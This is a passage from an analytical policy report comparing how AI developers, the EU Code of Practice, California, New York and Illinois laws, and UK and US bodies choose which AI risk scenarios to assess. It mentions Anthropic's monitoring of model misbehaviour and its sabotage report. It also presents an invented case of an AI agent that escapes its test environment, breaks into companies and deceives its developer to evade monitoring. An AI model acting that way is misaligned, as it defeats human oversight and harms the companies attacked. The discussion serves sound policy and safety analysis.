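### Does measurability decide what counts as a risk?

Developers have sensible reasons for keeping their lists short. OpenAI releases models often, so it wants automated tests it can run each time, backed by slower studies with experts. A threshold that requires the company to hold back a model needs some observable sign that the model has reached it. Otherwise staff could argue indefinitely about whether it had, and those who wanted to release the model would usually have the advantage.

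Limited staff time also restricts how many harms a developer can test for. In early 2026, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems produced around 10,000 alerts a week about possible bad behaviour by models used inside the company. Software filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 of the full records. Each additional kind of harm would need its own tests, and somebody would have to read the results.

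Both companies also give priority to harms that people can't undo. For example, a developer can correct a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it can't recall a pathogen that has been released. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many risks below the threshold for severe harm, and Anthropic says the same about its usage policy and its research on social effects.

The objection to such rules is that a company will prepare best for the harms it already knows how to test for. Mowshowitz argues that a preparedness framework should track risks long before they become problems. At that stage, people often have a worrying story but no good test. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the aims of Anthropic's policy, describes an early hope that such policies would encourage companies to tie capabilities to threat models. That works best if a company identifies the threat first and then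 looks for a test, because a company that starts with the available tests will find threats to match them.

The clearest example is OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to move nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked group to its research group. OpenAI pointed out that a weapon requires materials that are very hard to obtain, which is a reason to think the risk is smaller. It also said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This second reason limits what OpenAI can find out by itself, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous a model might be.

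The objection applies less well to Anthropic. It calls novel biological and chemical weapons an "inherently uncertain" threat but keeps them on its list. In February 2026 it also admitted that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed its older threshold for automated AI research, and that its assessments had become more subjective than it would like. Anthropic says this is why it wrote a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model didn't cross the threshold.

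A developer can keep a risk on its list without a decisive test and publish an argument about it instead. The argument may be weak, as METR thought Anthropic's was on automated research, but outsiders can criticise it. Under OpenAI's framework, a risk without a good test can go into a research category, and staff are supposed to develop a test for it. Persuasion could reasonably have gone there, and the framework doesn't explain why it didn't.

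## Which scenarios does the law require?

The law may require a developer to assess a harm that its own safety framework leaves out. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the simplest way to comply is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code must always consider four risks, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI stopped tracking in April 2025. California, New York and Illinois instead define "catastrophic risk" by how large the harm is and how it comes about. Neither approach provides ready-made scenarios.

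The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from an AI-risk non-profit. Companies may prove compliance without signing the Code, but the European Commission says that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty.

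### Four compulsory risks and a search for others

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's English text, gives the steps for identifying risks in Measure 2.1. Every signatory must include the four "specified" risks in Appendix 1.4:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes such attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
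- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Appendix 1.4 sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. A company may conclude that one of these risks is acceptable, but it has to analyse the risk first.

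Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. Suppose a company is about to release a model that landlords across Europe will use to screen tenants. Its staff start with five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include major accidents, loss of privacy, discrimination and concentration of power. They must also take account of past incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. One possible systemic risk they might identify is discrimination against applicants with foreign names.

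Next, the staff analyse each candidate. A systemic risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale through the companies and customers that use the model. Six further characteristics, such as harm that happens quickly or is difficult to reverse, can strengthen the case that a risk is systemic. The staff also consider 37 possible sources of risk, from a model's ability to evade oversight to the number of people using it.

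Finally, they decide which candidates are systemic. Discrimination by the screening model might not have the first characteristic. If a much weaker model would reject the same applicants, the company can argue that the harm isn't specific to advanced capabilities. That argument is weaker if the model discriminates because it can infer ethnicity from subtle clues in hundreds of pages of documents.

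### How many scenarios are "appropriate"?

Measure 2.2, a single sentence, requires signatories to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk they have identified, in an appropriate number and at an appropriate level of detail. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's edition defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for the intended purpose, which leaves most of the judgement to the company. One company could write two paragraphs about hackers while another writes 30 detailed attack plans. If the AI Office thought the two paragraphs were too little, it would have to explain why they weren't appropriate.

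The company starts its risk modelling with the scenarios and specifies how its model could lead to the harm in each one. If a scenario has a criminal gang shutting down a port, staff would work through the steps of the attack, much as Meta's staff do under its own framework. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the findings should inform the design of the tests. The company then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in words or numbers, and compares the result with criteria it set in advance.

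For the four specified risks, those criteria must include measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model hasn't reached. Under OpenAI's own framework, a risk has to be measurable before the company will track it, but the Code requires the company to cover manipulation, so it has to find a way to measure it. The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached so far.

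The choice of attacker in a scenario can affect how hard the testers push the model, because they must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the attackers would be. Testers need much less skill to match a lone teenager with a chat window than to match ten professional hackers with a modified copy of the model. The drafters limited this effect by also requiring state-of-the-art testing, whatever the scenario.

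A company that considers very few scenarios could also find it easier to get an exemption from independent external tests. It can skip these tests for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed if, among other conditions, it doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the new model. But the new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk, so a company's new flagship model would rarely qualify.

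The public may see little of this work, but the AI Office receives a report on each model, with redactions only where national security law requires them. In the report, the company must describe how it searched for risks, what it assumed about the model's use and what its risk modelling found. It doesn't have to list its scenarios separately, though the main ones would presumably appear in the modelling results.

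The company has to publish only a summary for everyone else, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. CSET criticises this limited disclosure for making outside scrutiny much harder. A water company that wants to know whether a developer has considered an attack on its pumps may not find out from the summary. Anthropic's list of eight sabotage pathways, published under its own policy, is more detailed than the high-level description that signatories must give the public.

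### The dispute over fundamental rights

The division between compulsory and other risks caused a dispute in March 2025, when the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared. Under the draft, signatories would commit to "selecting" the systemic risks significant enough to deserve further assessment. Its appendices separated the risks that companies had to assess from those they could assess voluntarily, which included various risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

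That month, lawmakers from several parties who had negotiated the AI Act objected in a letter to the Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the work on the Act in the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the EU's national governments during Spain's presidency. They argued that the drafters had confused which models pose systemic risk with which risks the providers of those models must assess. The Act allows the Commission to decide which models pose systemic risk by looking at their capabilities or reach. But the lawmakers argued that providers must assess every systemic risk, including those to fundamental rights and democracy, and that a code of practice had no authority to narrow that requirement.

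The difference would matter if the owner of a chatbot with 100 million European users quietly adjusted it to favour one party before an election. The chatbot could do harm without advanced capabilities because so many people use it. On the lawmakers' reading, its provider would have to assess this risk once the Act covered the model. If a systemic risk must be specific to advanced capabilities, the provider could argue for leaving it out.

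The Act's wording also supported the drafters, since it defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. In a statement accompanying the final Code in July 2025, the chairs of the safety chapter called this the core component of the definition. The drafters had also partly answered the lawmakers in the third draft's preamble, which made clear that a gap in the Code didn't release providers from their duty to assess systemic risks. But companies sign the Code partly to learn what that duty involves, so a general reminder wouldn't have helped them much.

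The lawmakers got some of what they wanted in the final text. Signatories must now consider risks to fundamental rights and society during the search, and the examples they must draw on include discrimination, freedom of expression and democratic processes. Harmful manipulation, one of the four compulsory risks, also covers some threats to democracy. However, the test of advanced capabilities remains. A company has to consider whether its tenant-screening model might discriminate, but it can still conclude that this isn't a systemic risk and write no scenario for it.

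### The AI Office's advice in 2026

Signatories of the Code have since formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently, according to the European Commission. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how companies could use information about a model's use after release. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a short account of the meeting, reports that this information can add to pre-release tests and help companies assess systemic risks.

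Usage data could improve a company's scenarios. For example, if it showed that thousands of small clinics were relying on a general chatbot to check prescriptions, the company would have a reason to write a scenario about medical errors. Usage data is less helpful for rare attacks, because an attacker may appear only once.

The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which set out what a company may do when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system. OpenAI's rule about relaxing its safeguards in such cases seems to be one. The AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. CADE's account includes no advice on how many scenarios a company should write or how detailed they should be.

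### Catastrophic risk in three American states

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk determines which scenarios are relevant, though it doesn't require developers to write any.

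The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to a certain kind of disaster. The disaster has to meet all of these conditions:

```
(more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or
 more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property)
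and a single incident
and (the model gives expert-level help with a chemical,
     biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or
     the model carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault,
     extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight, or
     the model evades the control of its developer or user)
```

The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires both harm on a set scale and one of three causes. A model that escapes its developer's control therefore doesn't pose a catastrophic risk unless the escape could also lead to harm on that scale. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think tank summary, lists the casualties and the three causes as though any one of them were enough.

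The law excludes three things: information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that involves other software if the model didn't contribute materially to it.

An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that this version covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability. Legislators later lowered the threshold to 50 and removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct." As a result, the definition covers smaller sudden disasters than before, but less of the harm that builds up over time.

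The original bill for New York's RAISE Act required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, which the Future of Privacy Forum considered a narrower standard than California's. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment repealed and replaced the original article (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

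Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect on the same day as New York's law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. In the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law and assess its internal controls. They don't have to consider whether the developer has overlooked a scenario.

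A scenario that falls outside California's definition will therefore usually fall outside all three. Starting by January 2027, California officials will review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and recommend whether to update them. The review doesn't include the definition of "catastrophic risk".

### Three cases under the EU and California texts

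Three invented cases show how much the two approaches differ. In the first, a small group uses a model's expert help to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station, where it kills 30 people and seriously injures 200. In the second, thousands of shops use a model to handle refunds, and over a year it wrongly refuses 40 million customers an average of $30 each. In the third, an AI agent leaves its test environment, breaks into three companies and copies their files. Nobody is hurt, and the repairs cost $20 million.

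| Case | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack | Compulsory risk | Covered |
| Wrongly refused refunds | The company decides whether the risk is systemic | Probably not covered |
| Break-in without casualties | Compulsory risk | Falls short of the damage threshold |

#### The chemical attack

Both texts clearly cover the chemical attack. In the EU, it falls under the first of the four specified risks. In California, the 230 casualties are well above the threshold, the release is a single incident, and the model helped with a chemical weapon. The main exception would be if the model had only repeated public instructions. But neither text requires a developer to examine this particular attack. A company could comply with the Code by writing its scenarios about a pathogen instead, if the AI Office accepted that as appropriate.

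If the group had instead used the model's advice to build a conventional bomb, the attack could have caused the same 230 casualties and still fallen outside California's definition. A conventional bomb isn't on the list of weapons, people directed the attack, and the model never escaped anyone's control. The bomb wouldn't be one of the Code's four specified risks either, but the Code would require the company to consider it as a possible risk to public security.

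California's definition has a similar gap for cyberattacks. The model must act without meaningful human oversight, so an attack on a hospital would seem to fall outside the definition if a gang approved each step, even if 60 patients died. The three AI-related cyberattacks in the UK's 2026 register would also be hard to fit in unless the attacker left the AI to work alone. They fit better under the Code's definition of cyber offence, which covers models that make attacks easier for malicious people.

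#### The refused refunds

The refunds add up to a large sum:

40,000,000 × $30 = $1.2 billion

That is above California's damage threshold if the customers' lost money counts as property. But 40 million refusals over a year are hard to describe as a single incident. The model would also have to do something on the list, and a mistaken refusal probably isn't theft. The earlier "course of conduct" wording would have helped with the single-incident requirement, but someone would still have had to show that a dangerous capability was involved.

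In the EU, the company might consider the refusals a risk to economic security, or to fundamental rights if they mostly affected one ethnic group. The harm depends heavily on the model's reach and could spread through thousands of businesses. But a cheap older model might make the same mistakes, and then the company could argue that the harm isn't specific to advanced capabilities. Two companies could reasonably come to different conclusions, and the public might never see either one's reasoning.

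#### The break-in

The break-in meets all of California's conditions except scale. An unsupervised model carried out a cyberattack and escaped its developer's control in a single incident, but the $20 million in damage was one-fiftieth of the $1 billion threshold. The definition is about risk, however, so if the same agent could plausibly do $1 billion of damage at a payment company next time, the developer should treat that possibility as a catastrophic risk.

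The rules for reporting past incidents are narrower. California requires a report if loss of control causes death or bodily injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. An escape that looks harmless could also count if the agent deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the agent escaped through an existing security gap without deceiving its developer, the incident might not qualify. Reports are normally due within 15 days of discovery.

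Under the Code, this case involves loss of control, which has no minimum level of damage. It may also involve cyber offence, if three companies are enough to count as large-scale. After learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company would normally have five days to send the AI Office a first report, or two days if the model had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. It would also have to take the incident into account whenever it searched for risks from then on, even if nobody at the company had imagined such a break-in beforehand.

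## Who writes the briefs and who is consulted?

Under the EU Code and the American state laws, a company assesses its own models and decides most of the details. Government and international reports involve many more people, who can affect the list of scenarios by setting the brief, supplying evidence, reviewing drafts or deciding what to publish.

The brief usually has the most influence on which scenarios a report covers. Suppose a government commissions a report on AI and elections, and a company persuades the minister to limit it to attacks on voting systems. That excludes persuasion by chatbots before anyone starts writing. Good reviewers could still improve the report, but only its coverage of attacks on voting systems.

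### The argument over the 2023 summit

On 24 May 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the government's account, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Six days later, the three executives signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, Sunak announced that the UK would host a global summit on AI safety.

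The government published the summit's scope that September. Officials limited it to the most capable general-purpose models, plus specialised ones with dangerous abilities, and focused on the risks of misuse and loss of control. They acknowledged that AI could also cause bias, misinformation and job losses, but thought other international forums were better placed to deal with those.

This sequence suggests that company leaders helped put extreme risks on the prime minister's agenda, but it doesn't show that they chose the scope. Leading academics signed the same statement, including Yoshua Bengio, who later led the International AI Safety Report. Officials may also have wanted a subject that no other forum already covered.

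Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) reports that more than 100 civil society organisations objected in an open letter two days before the summit. They told Sunak that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, quotes them as calling the event "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress complains that the organisers denied unions proper representation. She points out that AI already helps to decide who gets hired and fired.

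The critics had separate objections to the meeting's subject and its guest list. With more seats, unions could have raised hiring software, but the main subject would still have been biological weapons and rogue AI. The government did make some room for wider harms in a first-day discussion of frontier AI's effects on society, including elections and bias.

The critics were right that biased hiring software was already a problem, but their word "speculation" now looks too dismissive. By October 2026, the Cabinet Office was making emergency plans for incidents involving AI agents, which were part of what the letter had called speculation.

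Both the first British AI futures and the International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit. The British government also used the summit to announce a permanent AI Safety Institute.

### New remits for the British and American institutes

When the UK launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, its remit ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the complete loss of human control. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

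Kyle said that the institute's work wouldn't change, but the new remit affects which cases its staff are likely to study. In 2023, the institute could have studied a model that wrongly rejected thousands of benefit claims from one ethnic group, because its remit included social harms. Under the 2025 remit, it would have more reason to study a gang that used the same model to file thousands of false claims.

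The name changed three days after the UK joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The Government Office for Science cites that refusal as a sign that the UK has aligned more closely with the United States. Kyle may have had other reasons for the new name, but he presented no new evidence that bias had become less harmful.

The American institute's remit changed more sharply. The Biden administration had created the US AI Safety Institute within the national standards agency, NIST. On 3 June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI became the industry's main government contact for testing. Its job is to assess "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical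 weapons, look for backdoors in foreign AI systems, and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

This brief would clearly cover a Chinese model that secretly copied an American hospital's records, but not an American model that slowly made the hospital's doctors worse at diagnosis, partly because nobody could demonstrate that harm for years.

Mandates can grow as well as shrink, as the Cabinet Office's new work on AI agents shows.

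The British institute's remit matters for scenarios because its staff help to write them. One of its staff was on the team behind the 2026 futures, and the institute took part in the workshops. The axis now called "Security" no longer covers bias, which matches the institute's new priorities. But the Government Office for Science says it changed the axes in response to feedback from peer reviewers, so the match may be a coincidence.

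### Who supplies the evidence?

AI companies supplied a good deal of the evidence for the 2026 futures. The Government Office for Science lists 11 sources from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and two essays by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It also lists 11 from Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, and two from the AI Security Institute.

Some of this evidence is hard to get anywhere else. For example, the office reports that 79% of conversations on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, involved automating a task and 21% involved helping a person with it. The office uses these figures, which only Anthropic could easily have collected, to argue that programmers' tasks are especially open to replacement.

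In another case, the office made a company's warning sound firmer than it was. To explain why officials now take AI risks more seriously, it states that AI systems crossed critical thresholds in 2025 and cites an Anthropic announcement from that May. Anthropic had introduced stricter protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. The company hadn't determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but couldn't rule it out.

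The American government collects much of its evidence through public comments, which business dominates less than critics might expect. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by ten federal agencies. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

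In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources. All groups cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations produced over half of these self-citations. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone let companies control what regulators know.

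The word "alone" matters because a company can also explain its view in a private meeting. The researchers removed supplementary reports that commenters attached, so a company that sent a two-page letter with a long technical study might appear to have supplied very little. They also excluded 10,452 short submissions, about 80% of them from individuals, so the results mostly describe organisations.

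Supplying evidence doesn't guarantee influence. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may discuss a comment mainly so they can defend the rule in court.

### Who reviewed the British futures?

Thirteen departments and public bodies took part in workshops for the 2026 set, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. The Department for Work and Pensions isn't on the list, although it pays unemployment benefits and labour displacement is one of the six critical uncertainties. The department may have contributed in some other way, but an official who runs jobcentres would have been a useful critic of a scenario with recession-level unemployment.

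The Government Office for Science also names 16 outside experts who reviewed drafts or gave advice:

| Employer | Number | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 8 | Mike Wooldridge, Anton Korinek, Jessica Montgomery, Diane Coyle, Andy Cooper, Nigel Shadbolt, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jose Hernandez-Orallo |
| Think tanks and research organisations | 5 | Danny Buerkli, Megan Hughes, Hamish Hobbs, Rhea Subramanya, Sam Manning |
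| Companies | 3 | Shane Legg (Google DeepMind), Francesca Rossi (IBM), Mark Enzer (Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy) |

Only one of the 16 works for a company that builds frontier models, but none works for a trade union, a consumer group or a civil rights organisation. The open letter had complained about much the same absences in 2023. A union official might have asked why the office leaves users to develop the topic of job quality themselves, or what happens to a warehouse worker whose employer uses AI to set her shifts.

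Peer review had some visible effects, such as the separate axis for labour displacement, but the framework under review largely dated from 2023.

The office used company reviewers but still published conclusions that companies might dislike. It warns that the dominance of a few large technology companies could contribute to inequality, and that AI could cause existential harm unless governments intervene. Somebody may have persuaded the office to soften stronger criticism in the draft, but there is no public evidence of this.

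### The same people in several documents

Hamish Hobbs was the lead author of the OECD's four trajectories and one of the experts named in the British report, which cites his paper. In 2024, Francesca Rossi, the IBM researcher, co-chaired the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which later reviewed the trajectories. The International AI Safety Report used the OECD's trajectories, and its publisher, the AI Security Institute, helped produce the British futures.

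So an official who finds that all three documents take rapid progress seriously shouldn't count them as three independent opinions. They also share evidence, such as METR's task-length estimates. If those estimates were misleading, all three would be wrong in the same direction.

The overlap doesn't show that Hobbs or Rossi decided what went into the British report. Few people know the subject well, so governments will often consult the same people. The British set also differs from the OECD's in ways Hobbs could have objected to. For example, it has no equivalent of the OECD's stalled trajectory.

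At a meeting in June 2024, the OECD's experts disagreed about what to study. According to the OECD summary, several wanted more work on AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across most subjects, which some people expected by 2027. Others thought the subject already got too much attention, and one argued that big technology companies often promoted it to help secure funding. Another expert suggested surveying more academics and civil society groups, since governments already consulted the private sector regularly.

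By then, the group had surveyed its more than 65 members to identify 38 possible future risks and was reducing these to a top ten. With a list that long, who answers the survey could easily decide which risk gets the last place in the top ten.

### Who decides what to publish?

Outsiders can criticise a list of scenarios only if they can see it. The Government Office for Science held back its first set for more than a year. As a result, unions and charities couldn't comment on the lack of a benign scenario while departments were first deciding how to use the set. In the United States, Tran and colleagues had to file freedom of information requests for 146 comments that agencies had not released.

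Institutions also differ in what they publish about their experts. The OECD summary describes the disagreements but doesn't identify who held each view, because the meeting's rules barred attributing remarks. The Government Office for Science names its experts but doesn't publish what they told it. Readers therefore can't tell whether the remark about funding in the OECD summary came from a company's rival, or whether Legg wanted the British report's "Take-Off" to be more or less alarming.

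Either officials or the writers can make the final decision. The British scenarios are a government publication, whereas the International AI Safety Report lets its writers reject comments from the governments' panel.

### What research on industry influence has found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful study for this question because it draws on interviews with policy experts about how companies exert influence. The researchers held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They spoke mainly to Americans from government, universities and civil society, and approached nobody who worked at the time for a developer of general-purpose models.

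The study defines regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, if a company persuades a government to fund better defences against biological weapons and the public benefits, that isn't capture, even if the company wrote the proposal.

The channels that came up most often were:

| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
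| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through universities | 10 |
| Controlling what information policymakers get | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the kind of influence closest to the choice of scenarios. One British think tank expert described companies holding workshops for policymakers on which harms from AI matter most. An AI ethics researcher thought that attention to text and image generators let military, police and surveillance uses go unnoticed. Others worried that companies' voluntary policies, including Anthropic's, would set the agenda for regulation. Later laws give this worry some support, since California now requires large developers to publish frameworks much like those companies had already written.

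Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to keep out competitors. Most didn't think industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI at that point, although many worried about how much influence companies had.

The numbers in the table don't measure influence. The researchers showed the interviewees a list of possible channels and asked which were most relevant, so the answers partly reflect that list. The interviewees included nobody from a developer to give the developers' side, and the interviews took place before most of the laws and reports of 2025 and 2026. The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to agree on when a policy harms the public interest.

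Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news coverage instead. They defined 27 ways companies can influence regulation and found 249 examples in 100 articles about four events, including the 2023 British summit. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, a different message from the warnings about extinction that the open letter objected to.

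Birhane and colleagues chose articles about major political events, where lobbying is especially likely, and they state that they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs. Their work is therefore more useful as a catalogue of capture methods than as evidence of how common capture is. They also say the EU Code was diluted until protections for human rights became optional, but this view represents one side of the dispute over its drafting.

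### When the companies know most

Governments have good reason to consult AI companies, which hold much of the relevant knowledge. A company's staff know what an unreleased model can do, how it behaved during training and what criminals try to do with the company's models. University researchers may have to wait until a model is released to study it. If officials had refused to talk to developers in 2026, they would have written about models that were months out of date.

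The same person can be both well informed and self-interested. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where former senior officials who now worked for a cryptocurrency exchange combined real expertise on cybercrime with points that suited their employer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the same problem with technology companies. It argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for help to companies that have a stake in the answer.

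Waiting for independent evidence also has drawbacks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies directly influence the research on AI, and that calls for more evidence have often served as an excuse for delay. Officials who left out every danger that only a company had seen could omit some of the most serious ones.

Industry advice has sometimes made official accounts of AI risk more severe. The executives' warnings in 2023 came shortly before a summit on extreme risks, and Britain used Anthropic's 2025 precaution as part of its case for updating the scenarios. These cases are evidence against the simplest theory of industry influence, that companies always play down danger.

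Critics can reply that companies exaggerate remote dangers to attract investors or distract from present harms. They may be right, but if both reassurance and alarm count as signs of self-interest, severity alone can't show whether a claim is self-interested. It is more informative to look at what the company gains or loses by making the claim. Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4 came with stricter protections that the company had to build and maintain. By contrast, the Government Office for Science cites Altman for the claim that China's energy production will give it a long-term advantage in AI. His company would benefit if Western governments responded by approving more power stations and data centres.

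## Which plausible cases do the reports leave out?

Official and company reports give little space to several plausible ways that AI could do serious harm. Six are worth checking for:

- People gradually lose influence over governments and companies as AI takes over more decisions.
- An official or a company insider uses AI to seize power.
- A model does harm inside the company that is developing it, before release.
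- AI agents with different owners set off a failure that none of the owners intended.
- AI slowly damages people's skills, relationships or trust.
- AI systems fail during another emergency, such as a flood.

In the table below, "developed" means the writers explain how the case would unfold and what would follow, and "mentioned" means they give it only a few words or sentences. The OECD column covers the four main trajectories. The register column covers entries that officials have publicly linked to AI, and the Anthropic column covers the company's policy and its February 2026 report.

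| Case | British futures | OECD trajectories | UK register | Anthropic | EU's four compulsory risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of influence | Mentioned in Transformation Economy | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Seizure of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned, but only as theft of a model by insiders | Absent, though manipulation covers one method |
| Harm inside a developer | Mentioned in Take-Off | Absent | Absent | Developed in the sabotage pathways | Mentioned, as part of loss of control |
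| Failures among agents with different owners | Mentioned in Open Frontier | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Slow social harm | Developed in several futures | Absent | Absent, but in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* | Absent, left to other teams | Absent |
| AI failure during another crisis | Absent | Absent | Absent, though digital failure has its own entry | Absent | Absent |

The OECD column is empty because the trajectories describe what AI can do and don't cover its harms. The Government Office for Science touches on four of the six cases, the most of any report, but in uneven depth. Young people's reliance on AI companions appears in two of its scenarios. In Augmented Growth, workers' mental skills deteriorate, and many struggle to do their jobs when the AI fails. Open Frontier mentions failures among groups of agents in three words, as one of several ways that operators lose control.

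### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument for this case, which requires neither hostile AI nor a sudden leap in capability. It starts from the idea that governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers. People also have formal means of control, such as votes, but those work better when the same people can refuse to cooperate.

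AI could weaken this dependence in several areas at once. It would take over work because it is cheaper, so wages would make up a smaller share of national income. Governments would get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, and machines would replace the clerks and soldiers who might have refused an unjust order. AI would also write and select more of what people read and watch, and content might spread regardless of whether it is good for them.

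Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. The companies that own the AI can spend more on lobbying, and politicians who depend on the taxes those companies pay have a reason to listen. A country that slows down risks falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, which they regard as an existential catastrophe.

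Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on work. A strike by half the workforce then threatens 30% of its revenue. If AI takes over most jobs and taxes on work fall to 10% of revenue, the same strike threatens only 5%. Ministers can then ignore a strike with little loss of revenue, even though workers still have the right to strike.

Most of the elements are already in Transformation Economy, where income tax revenue falls, profits go abroad, and managers overrule AI less and less. The Government Office for Science even says in its outlook to 2040 that people will probably become increasingly disempowered as they hand over more key decisions, whether or not the systems remain secure. But the office treats the fall in tax revenue as a budget problem and doesn't connect it to the reasons a government has to listen to its citizens, a connection that is central to Kulveit and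 colleagues' argument.

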